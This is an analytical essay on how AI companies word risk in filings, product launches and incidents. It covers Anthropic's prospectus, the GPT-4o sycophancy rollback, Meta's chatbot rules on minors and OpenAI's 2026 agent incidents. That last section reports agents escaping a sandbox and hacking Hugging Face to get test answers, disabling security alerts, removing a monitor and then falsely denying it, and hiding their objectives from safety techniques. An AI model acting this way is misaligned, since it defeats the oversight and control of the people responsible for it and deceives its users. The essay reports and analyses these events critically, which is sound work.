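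In September, The State of AI, a news site, predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophic risk in its prospectus as legal liability, regulation and reputational harm, and would avoid the blunt terms of Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had spoken publicly about human extinction. The prediction was about half right. Anthropic did describe the risk this way in many places, but it also referred directly to existential risk. Readers know that a prospectus is written for investors, so this wording is poor evidence that its writers were afraid of moral language.

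Some critics nevertheless find the wording evasive. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, counts 135 uses of "harm" or "harmful" but accuses Anthropic of euphemism and comical understatement. In one passage he quotes, Anthropic describes how a flaw in one model could spread to later versions and compound in ways that are hard to detect. It warns that its ability to deploy "useful AI models could be adversely affected", but does not mention what a flawed model might do to anyone outside the company.

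Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He thinks the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. His point about the passive fits Anthropic's main sentence on the risk, which Ortutay quotes as saying that it arises particularly if AI systems "were misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". This is Bandura's agentless passive, and it leaves out who would allow the systems that much autonomy, which could well be Anthropic.

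Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic is much more direct about what could go wrong and whose systems would be responsible. In a passage Nolan quotes, the company explains that "our models" write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research. If those models are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend, they could undermine that research or end up "operating outside of our intended controls". Anthropic also discloses that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives.

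"Could pose" also fits almost any probability. Nolan reports that Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A reader who knows this will take the sentence about existential risk much more seriously than one who assumes that lawyers added it to be thorough. That assumption is easy to make because the sentence appears among 93 pages of risks, which also include losing key staff and running short of computing power.

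The law encourages candour in these filings, because investors who lose money can sue over a risk that the company left out. But it can also discourage candour. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, quotes Anthropic's warning in the same filing that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". General Motors' trainers had the same fear when they told engineers to avoid words like "defect". Anthropic listed this fear as a risk and, at least in this filing, kept using words that could be used against it.

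### Does naming extinction hide other harms?

Leaders of several of these companies have spoken openly about the worst outcomes for years. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Mission vocabulary has therefore not stopped these three companies from mentioning catastrophic risk in public.

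Critics reply that talk of a huge, abstract danger can draw attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. Chakravorti makes a version of this argument about Anthropic's filing. He compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he keeps, compiled with the charity Oxfam. He found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once, in passing, and did not mention deskilling, in which people lose abilities by letting a machine do the work. His examples of people missing from the filing include someone in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined, and a Kenyan worker who had the traumatic job of labelling toxic content.

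Chakravorti doesn't attribute any of these three cases to Anthropic's products, and he accepts that a prospectus isn't meant to account for everyone the industry has harmed. He suggests that Anthropic publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harms to people other than investors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already has to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but Chakravorti thinks its reports so far describe effort rather than results.

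Some experimental evidence goes against the broader claim that talk of catastrophic risk distracts people from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about catastrophic dangers became more concerned about them but no less concerned about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation.

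The members of the public in that experiment could worry about both without giving anything up. A company has limited safety staff, and an hour that one of them spends on bioweapons can't be spent on lonely users. Crowding out could therefore happen inside a company even if it doesn't happen in people's minds. Staff assignments and the problems that delay a launch would show whether it does, but missions and prospectuses don't contain that information.

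Warnings about abstract danger can also fail to draw moral attention to particular decisions. "AI could pose existential risks to humanity" implies nothing about whether to release the invented company's health assistant on Monday. An employee can agree with the sentence, and admire the company for publishing it, without noticing that releasing the assistant could kill a heart patient. The companies' openness about extinction is good evidence that their leaders are not mute on that subject, but much weaker evidence about how product teams see the harms they could cause this week.

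### What an OpenAI founder wrote in private

Showing that someone said less than they believed requires a record of the belief, which public documents don't provide. Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued it and accused its other leaders of betraying its nonprofit purpose. During the case, his lawyers obtained a rare record of this kind in private notes by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and another of its founders.

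In November 2017, Brockman was considering whether to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company without Musk. He wrote that it would be wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt" to "steal" the nonprofit from Musk. He also didn't want to say he was committed to the nonprofit, because if OpenAI changed its structure three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI's tax return for that year described its goal as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

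OpenAI answered in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk had taken the notes out of context. It said that Musk had agreed in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm, and that the negotiations failed because he demanded control. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, quoted the notes in January 2026 when she ruled that the case should go to trial. The case concerned what OpenAI had promised Musk and whether it had kept those promises, so a verdict could not settle whether OpenAI's founders habitually kept moral concerns to themselves.

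The notes are unusually good evidence of what Brockman was thinking, because he wrote them at the time and not for an audience. He was plainly not suffering from ethical fading, since he described the choice in moral terms and recognised that he would be wronging a particular colleague. The contrast with the tax return is weaker evidence of moral muteness than it looks, because Brockman was weighing an option and OpenAI did not set up its for-profit subsidiary until 2019. We would also need to know what he told Musk and the others in conversation before calling him morally mute. The notes are about ownership and honesty between founders, so they don't show whether anyone at OpenAI privately thought a model too dangerous to release but described the problem to colleagues in milder terms.

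## How AI companies word product decisions and incidents

Brockman's notes were about who would control OpenAI, not about a product that might hurt somebody. Companies rarely publish what their staff say about such products unless something has gone wrong. Three cases, two at OpenAI and one at Meta, have left enough of a record to compare the words staff used internally with the words the company used in public. Because all three became known through failures, they can't show how companies usually discuss a release.

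### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced its model's flattery to training, in which a model learns to produce answers that earn high scores, or "reward signals". OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

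Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and personality, ran safety tests, and tried the new version on a small group of users in A/B tests. The safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. Experts also talked to the model, a step staff called a "vibe check". OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had built one in 2022.

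Some of the experts said the model "felt" slightly off. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes what happened next, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Staff called the new version HH. In A/B tests, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

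The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers raised this concern. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. If the people who approved the launch heard only that HH felt off, they may not have understood the objection, but if they heard that it flattered people, they understood the objection and trusted the figures more.

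Sam Altman announced that the GPT‑4o update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". A few days later, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous", said that desirable qualities can have "unintended side effects", and acknowledged that sycophancy could cause distress. OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May was much more specific. It said that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

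OpenAI also described the decision openly. The update had good results, but experts had subjective doubts about it. OpenAI chose to launch because the users who tried the update liked it, and it now calls this "the wrong call". It has promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding a sycophancy test to its launch process and promised to list known limitations when it announces small updates.

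A term is a euphemism if it keeps readers from telling what the harm is, who suffers it or who causes it. "Sycophancy" is not a euphemism by this test, because it names what the model does, and OpenAI explained in its May account how this could hurt people. "Felt off" leaves out both the harm and the user, though it may have been an honest report from a tester who had noticed something and couldn't yet explain it.

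OpenAI's description of the March version it restored as "more balanced" is harder to defend. That version was more balanced than HH, but Altman himself wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding. Users who read only OpenAI's description would not have learned that the March version also flattered people.

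The restored version may have mattered more than HH. The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. HH was available for only a few days, so plainer wording at its launch could have prevented few of them.

OpenAI calls its wider aim "healthy engagement". A spokesperson said the company tracks whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. But people may also return because they have come to depend on it. Usage figures can't distinguish between these reasons, so calling the engagement "healthy" is an assumption. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more.

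### Meta's grid of acceptable replies

Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document was more than 200 pages long and set out for Meta's staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could say on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it, according to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

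*Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats* describes a document that paired sample prompts with acceptable and unacceptable replies and gave the reasoning. Some of the rules appear in Jackson (2025), *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, and others in the Global News text.

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a child | "Romantic or sensual" talk | Describing sexual actions to the child in roleplay |
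| A child's appearance | Describing the child as attractive | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Groups protected from discrimination | Statements that demean them | Statements that dehumanise them |
| Violence in images | Adults, even elderly ones, being punched or kicked | Death or gore |

The people who wrote the rules said that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so "acceptable" meant only that a contractor should let the reply through.

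Much of this language passes the test as an instruction to contractors. They have to judge large numbers of replies consistently, and a sample reply next to each rule shows them exactly what it allows. "Romantic or sensual" is milder than "sexualised", but nobody who read it beside the word "child" and a sample reply could have mistaken its meaning. However, the quoted rules label replies "acceptable" without describing the harm the conversation might do to the child.

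The layout may also have affected what reviewers thought about. In each row, they had to distinguish between two kinds of reply. Ethical fading could occur if someone checking hundreds of rows concentrated on the difference between "attractive" and "sexually desirable" without asking why a chatbot should comment on a child's looks at all. But there is no record of what the approvers were thinking, and some may not have read every page.

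Other staff at Meta objected in plain words to a closely related product. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report carried by DZRH News, quotes their messages, which became public in January 2026 when New Mexico's attorney general filed them in a lawsuit against the company. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that letting adults create romantic chatbots that played people under 18 was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this because "it sexualizes minors".

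Sinha called such characters "U18 romantic AI's". Davis stated the harm and the victim in three words, so the abbreviation hid nothing in this exchange, though a term like "U18" can make a child sound like a product category. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, thought the approach unwise, asked whether sexual conversations with teenagers were "really what we want these products to be known for", and mentioned the backlash that would follow. He may have been expressing a moral concern in terms of reputation, though we can't tell from one email what else he believed.

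According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, Mark Zuckerberg thought the "narrative" should rest on "general principles of choice and non-censorship". He also wanted the rules to be less restrictive than staff had proposed, and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex. Choice is a moral value and a serious argument for letting adults talk to a chatbot as they like, but it is a poor description of a policy on children because it leaves out the children the safety staff were worried about.

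According to messages from the following month, Zuckerberg had also rejected parental controls, and staff were working on romantic chatbots that users under 18 could talk to. However, Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of cherry-picking. He pointed out that the same documents show Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have explicit chatbots and that adults should not be able to create underage romantic ones.

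The state won its case in March 2026, when a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties (Fortune, 2026). The suit was mainly about children's safety on Meta's platforms and the company's statements about it, so the verdict doesn't settle who decided what about chatbots.

Meta confirmed that the content standards were authentic. After Reuters sent questions, Meta removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Stone said that Meta should never have allowed such conversations and called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had asked about, and it declined to share the revised standards. It later changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers, according to The Decoder (2025), and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to AI companions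 until it had built a new version of them.

Meta's reply used the word "erroneous", which suggests a slip, but several departments had approved the document. Markey, a US senator who had already urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, told the company that the passage's inclusion was "inexplicable". Meta could have explained it by telling the public who wrote the passage and whether the approvers had read it. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the passage was a mistake or a policy that Meta later regretted.

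### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, AI agents built on OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI reported two smaller cases in October. In one, an agent doing a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. In the other, an agent removed a monitoring program and then told the user it had not.

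Very little of what OpenAI's staff wrote before the July break-in is public. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in July, the leaders who handled it didn't know how significant the earlier signs were. They oversaw security repairs, and the tests resumed.

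OpenAI's leaders dealt with a security fault in one piece of software when the agents' behaviour was the larger problem. This looks a little like General Motors treating a dangerous ignition switch as a matter of customer satisfaction. But without the May team's messages, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that team understated the danger or described it well to the wrong people.

The public wording changed a good deal over three months. OpenAI used the first two expressions below in its 21 July statement (OpenAI, 2026) and the next two in its August account. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes the last two from the October report.

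| OpenAI's wording | Plain description | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| "Partner to address security incident" | Our AI agents broke into another company's computers, and we are working with that company on the response | Not as a headline; the text below it names the models and Hugging Face |
| "Reduced cyber refusals" | We had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks | Yes for security specialists; other readers need the plain version |
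| "Misaligned" | The agents acted against the aims of their assigned tasks | Yes, because a list of what they did follows |
| "Warning shot" | Agents have done damage, and more capable ones could do worse | Partly |
| "Benign" over-persistence | The agent may have weakened a safety monitor through excessive zeal for its task | Yes as a possible cause; no as a name for what happened |
| "Falsely claimed" | The agent told the user something untrue | Yes |

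OpenAI called its models' break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot", which conveys that worse could follow, and used the phrase to argue for stronger safeguards. But a warning shot is normally fired on purpose and aimed to miss, whereas OpenAI did not intend the break-in and Hugging Face suffered it. The phrase makes the event sound like a message about the future, which suits a company that wants to look forward. OpenAI did state in the same account that its models had compromised Hugging Face's systems, so the phrase didn't hide what happened.

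OpenAI had discussed "persistence" since July. It warned in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the persistence of long-running models gives them more chances to take "unwanted actions". The word is useful to engineers because it separates two causes that need different fixes. An agent that is too determined to finish a task needs training in when to stop, but one that tends to avoid being watched is a much more serious problem. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI had not decided which problem it had and admitted that it had no "satisfying explanation".

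In that phrase, "benign" describes the suspected cause, but a hurried reader could easily take it to describe the effect. Whatever the cause, an agent that switches off security alerts leaves the company less able to notice the next failure. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the independent evaluator METR, uses blunter terms, scoring each incident for "overreach" and "deception". Of the 44 incidents it had catalogued, 25 involved elements of both.

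Blunter wording is not always more accurate. TechSpot's headline *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails, and then lied* replaces OpenAI's "falsely claimed" with "lied", which implies that the agent meant to deceive. OpenAI had established that the statement was false, but not why the agent made it, so the company's wording is better here.

Journalists also softened the events. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) describes the models as having "inadvertently hacked" Hugging Face. The agents broke in to get test answers, so the accident was OpenAI's failure to contain them. Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) is more vivid, but "went rogue" puts all the responsibility on the model.

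OpenAI was plainer than either about its own part. It wrote that it had not applied the safeguards from its public products to these tests and that its monitors were not running on them. It said its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report as showing that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI's own statement that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response differs in tone but gives nearly the same information.

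OpenAI also locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now expects staff to pause the relevant activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These expensive decisions suggest that OpenAI wanted to do more than sound concerned when it used the phrase "warning shot".

### How much credit do the disclosures deserve?

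A company that publishes a list of its own failures is difficult to accuse of moral muteness. In the August account, OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that its models could now allow "real loss of control". It also reproduced text the agents had generated, including a passage that described the intrusion as "clearly unethical". The May 2025 account of the flattery also improved on the company's first post. Willison (2025), who had found the first post "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem of a computer outage.

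That comparison also suggests that a post-mortem in product language can be excellent and still leave readers unsure who was in danger. Engineers write outage post-mortems to find out which part of a system failed and how to stop it failing again. In the 2025 account, OpenAI used this form well to explain the training signals and the gaps in its tests, but it said much less about anyone the flattery might have hurt.

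Frank wording can also serve the company. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes how OpenAI's July statement divided readers. In the statement, OpenAI wrote of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. Admitting that a product is dangerously good at hacking comes close to advertising it. Dramatic language about risk is therefore not proof of candour, though its promotional value doesn't make the statement untrue.

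Whether a company discloses an incident can matter more than how it words the disclosure. OpenAI's agents also wrote to outside websites, and researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki for software developers. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet about this for weeks. After the researchers published their findings, the company acknowledged the omission and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It now calls the episode the "wiki incident", a bland name that withholds far less from the public than the weeks of silence did.

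Post-mortems are also written after the harm, when the company has to explain itself, so their wording may be quite different from how its staff talked before the launch.

### Other explanations for the decisions

Poor metrics explain the flattery case better than wording does. OpenAI had no sycophancy score to weigh against its A/B tests, which rewarded flattery because people enjoy it. Even a tester who described the problem in precise, alarming terms would have had no number to set against those results. Ethics staff at other technology companies had the same difficulty when they tried to present fairness as product quality. But wording and metrics are hard to separate here, because a company that talks about its products mainly in figures will tend to treat a concern without a figure as a matter of taste, or a "vibe".

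Competition probably mattered as well. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This came six months after HH, so it can't directly explain that launch, but it shows that pressure for growth continued after the company had learned the effects of flattery. In the 2026 case, OpenAI restarted its tests within days of the outage, which could reflect hurry or a sincere belief that it had fixed the problem.

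Legal advice is the explanation with the least evidence. Lawyers might tell staff not to write "harm" or "unsafe", as General Motors' trainers told engineers to avoid "defect", but no list of words to avoid has come to light in these three cases. The closest evidence is a claim by Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, that the company's lawyers interfered with research on young people's safety, which does not concern the wording of the chatbot rules. *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* reports that Meta considered Sattizahn's testimony irrelevant to the New Mexico case.

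The decision-makers may also have understood the objection and gone ahead anyway. This explanation fits Meta's companion chatbots best. If the filing gives a fair picture, the safety staff wrote that the product sexualised minors, and "GenAI leadership" rejected their request for parental controls, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Neither moral muteness nor ethical fading among the safety staff would explain that outcome.

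OpenAI's staff had also discussed emotional harm in plain terms long before HH. In 2020 they argued in memos and on Slack about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to offer chatbot friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought working with Replika was risky, while others argued that adults should be free to choose. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". People at OpenAI therefore had the vocabulary to discuss the danger in 2025, though many had joined after the Replika debate and may never have heard about it.

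To show that wording changed a launch decision, a researcher would need the documents that decision-makers read beforehand. Earlier drafts would help, especially if someone had replaced a plain sentence with a milder one. The researcher would also need evidence that the wording led readers to misunderstand the danger, such as messages from the time that describe it wrongly.

A company could also test the effect of wording by giving the HH file to experienced launch reviewers who didn't know the case. Half would read that testers thought the model felt off, and half that it flattered people and encouraged bad decisions. Both groups would also need to see the same sample conversations, because the second description contains more information. If reviewers who read the milder version still approved the launch more often, the wording would be responsible. If the difference disappeared once everyone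 had seen the conversations, the original problem was missing information, which the company could fix by attaching transcripts to its launch documents.

Meta's standards come close to a natural test of whether wording keeps employees from seeing an ethical problem, and the result counts against that explanation. The sentence about romantic talk with a child was clear enough to shock outsiders as soon as they read it, yet several departments had approved the document that contained it. Meta withdrew the passage only after Reuters asked about it, when the wording was the same but Meta knew the public was about to read it.

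## What AI company employees say about speaking of risk

Incident documents show what staff wrote about a product, but rarely whether they felt free to write it. Many employees publicly described how free they felt in 2026.

Jacob Coxon researched pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote in a post that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (reproduced in Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). His wording makes clear who might be harmed and who would be responsible.

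In October, New York Magazine ran interviews with eight people, including Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The Chinese commentator 不懂经 (2026) retells the interviews in Chinese in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, so the article is a better guide to what the eight meant than to their exact words. Coxon recalled that the job at first felt like any other mathematical research. He knew the industry was important, but thought he could leave the philosophical questions and the strategy to others. By the time he resigned, he was frightened of the next model Anthropic planned to train or, if not that one, the one after it.

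This sounds like ethical fading, and absorbing technical work could well cause it, but two other readings fit Coxon's account. He may have seen the issue and left it to somebody else, which is closer to what Bandura describes as playing down one's own part in a harm. Or he may have become more alarmed because the danger had grown. Coxon feared a model that could think up research ideas as good as a person's, so that researchers would only have to tell it to do good research, and such a model seemed much further off in 2023.

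Coxon doesn't blame vocabulary either. He describes the subject matter of the job, whereas Carol Cohn could list the terms that had displaced her concerns. He comes closest to discussing wording in an appeal to other researchers, quoted by Fortune (2026), asking whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". The phrase resembles Bandura's agentless passive because it leaves out the researchers who are making it happen. But Coxon offered it as a thought his readers would recognise, not as a report of something said in a meeting.

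### What each explanation predicts

An employee who kept quiet about risk may have feared losing their job, found moral talk out of place, or not been thinking about the risk at all. Fear of losing a job can cause moral muteness, but the managers Bird and Waters studied also kept quiet when they risked only looking weak or spoiling the mood, so it helps to separate that fear from muteness. Other employees spoke plainly about risk, and the company went ahead anyway.

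| Explanation | What the employee should later report | What should end the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of reprisal | "I saw the danger and knew what speaking would cost me" | Leaving, anonymity or legal protection |
| Muteness without any threat | "I saw it, but I called it a quality problem because that was how we talked" | Colleagues or bosses who start using moral terms |
| Ethical fading | "I didn't think of it that way at the time" | Something that brings the issue back into view |
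| Open objection, overruled | "I said it plainly and they carried on" | Nothing, since there was no silence |

### Speaking plainly and changing nothing

Most of the published accounts resemble the last row. 不懂经 concludes that the people New York Magazine interviewed had long known that AI was dangerous, and that some had joined these companies for that reason. They lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Of the five interviewees the article names, only Coxon says the danger became vivid to him while he was doing the work.

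Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, tried to change the company from inside. He found its leaders very good at listening carefully and saying they agreed, but they then did nothing. Coxon said that at Anthropic, as long as both sides stayed polite, one person could tell another that they were about to push the world towards destruction, and then end the Zoom call. He also said staff wrote essays to argue with each other.

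According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff called themselves "ants" and willingly moved to duller, lower-status jobs for the sake of the mission, yet they still argued about the mission. Their arguing is nearly the reverse of the silence that Waters and Bird found among groups of managers in 1987. It also counts a little against the idea that a strong mission makes doubters look disloyal.

Politeness may have some of the same effects as silence, though. A listener who has often heard the same warning in the same even tone can come to treat it as a colleague's well-known opinion, which they respect but set aside.

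Jeff Wu has the most to say about mission language, because he worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He spent six years at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and has since left. In his account, OpenAI emphasised the enormous benefits of AI, so it needed to play down the most extreme risks to some extent. Anthropic emphasised the danger, he says, and needed a story in which its competitors were the villains. In that story, OpenAI and China were irresponsible, so Anthropic had to keep racing.

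If Wu is right, OpenAI's hopeful language and Anthropic's fearful language supported the same decision. Only OpenAI's involves saying less about risk. Anthropic's is closer to Bandura's moral justification, since it treats the danger of AI as the reason to build it. Kokotajlo calls this kind of reasoning "moral debt", in which a company takes risks now to gain power and credibility and promises to do good with them later.

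But staying ahead might make everyone safer if a more careless company would otherwise lead. An employee who has weighed this argument and accepted it has not lost sight of the ethical question. Wu describes the arguments he heard and how they fitted the companies' interests, but that doesn't show whether they were sound.

Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI, noticed that safety debates had long focused on present harms, such as discrimination, and the distant prospect of human extinction, with less attention to the economic upheaval in between. Something similar happened in the teams that set concerns aside as out of "scope". Colleagues may have no regular occasion to discuss job losses, even if they talk freely about human extinction.

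Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote to colleagues as he was leaving in February 2026 that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). His colleagues evidently discussed their values. He didn't say why he was leaving, so it is unclear which actions he meant.

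### David Robinson on the release schedule

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic in October 2026. He had led work on the company's framework for dealing with severe risks and overseen the safety reports for twelve releases of its most advanced models. According to the Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he thinks OpenAI isn't showing "the level of care" that AI needs.

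不懂经 summarises the essay as a criticism of constant sprinting. Robinson and his colleagues went from one release to the next with very little time to consider fundamental changes. OpenAI would release a product, find the problems and then add protections, trusting that it could solve whatever came up. Robinson thinks this helped the company grow but becomes too risky as the possible failures get worse. He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where an ordinary human mistake can't lead to disaster.

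Robinson's job was to describe risks in writing, so muteness is a poor explanation for what he saw. His account fits a product frame much better, and that frame didn't depend on euphemism. A team that always expects another version tends to ask whether it can fix a fault later. That question is sensible when the fault is a slow menu, but not when it causes harm that nobody can undo. In the invented case of the health assistant, the employee who wrote "fix in the next update" was thinking this way.

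Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, had already made this complaint when he left in May 2024, saying that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Neither Leike nor Robinson describes people who failed to notice the risks. People who knew what they were neglecting could, for lack of time, make the same decisions as people affected by ethical fading.

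### Fear of reprisal at OpenAI

The evidence that employees fear speaking about risk is more specific than the evidence of moral muteness. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company let him keep equity he had already earned only if he signed a non-disparagement agreement. He refused, and eventually kept the equity. Fortune (2024) quotes him describing a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff over what was appropriate to publish.

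In June 2024 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking the companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against people who raise risks publicly after other routes have failed. About half of the signatories withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). People sign anonymously when they want to say something and expect to suffer for it, whereas people who find moral talk embarrassing would probably not have signed at all.

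By 2026 many employees were speaking under their own names. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes leading researchers who disagreed online with company strategy. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some of them had criticised. Several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

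These people were unusually safe, however. Curi reports that competition for talent had pushed pay for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, so their employers had strong reason to keep them. Their candour is weak evidence of what a contractor or a junior product manager could safely say.

At about the same time, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety bodies, they write that until then staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They say the firings, and what OpenAI has told people about them, have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

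OpenAI gives a different reason for the firings. It said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said each had done so more than once. It also shared a memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

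The three fired employees dispute this. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, said the company told him orally, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI blamed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct without disclosing the specific reasons, and did not link the firings to METR.

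Outsiders can't determine who is right about the firings. The two sides more or less agree about the earlier period, since an OpenAI spokesperson also told Curi that the company has "a lot of debate" inside it. Both have a motive for saying so, because OpenAI wants to look open and the researchers' complaint is stronger if the company used to be. The researchers' claim that OpenAI has had an open culture "since its inception" is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's account of 2024. Wang interned in 2019 and returned in 2025, so she was away during the period he describes. The accounts may also concern different kinds of speech. Kokotajlo was talking about publishing research, and a company can allow fierce arguments on its internal channels while controlling what employees make public.

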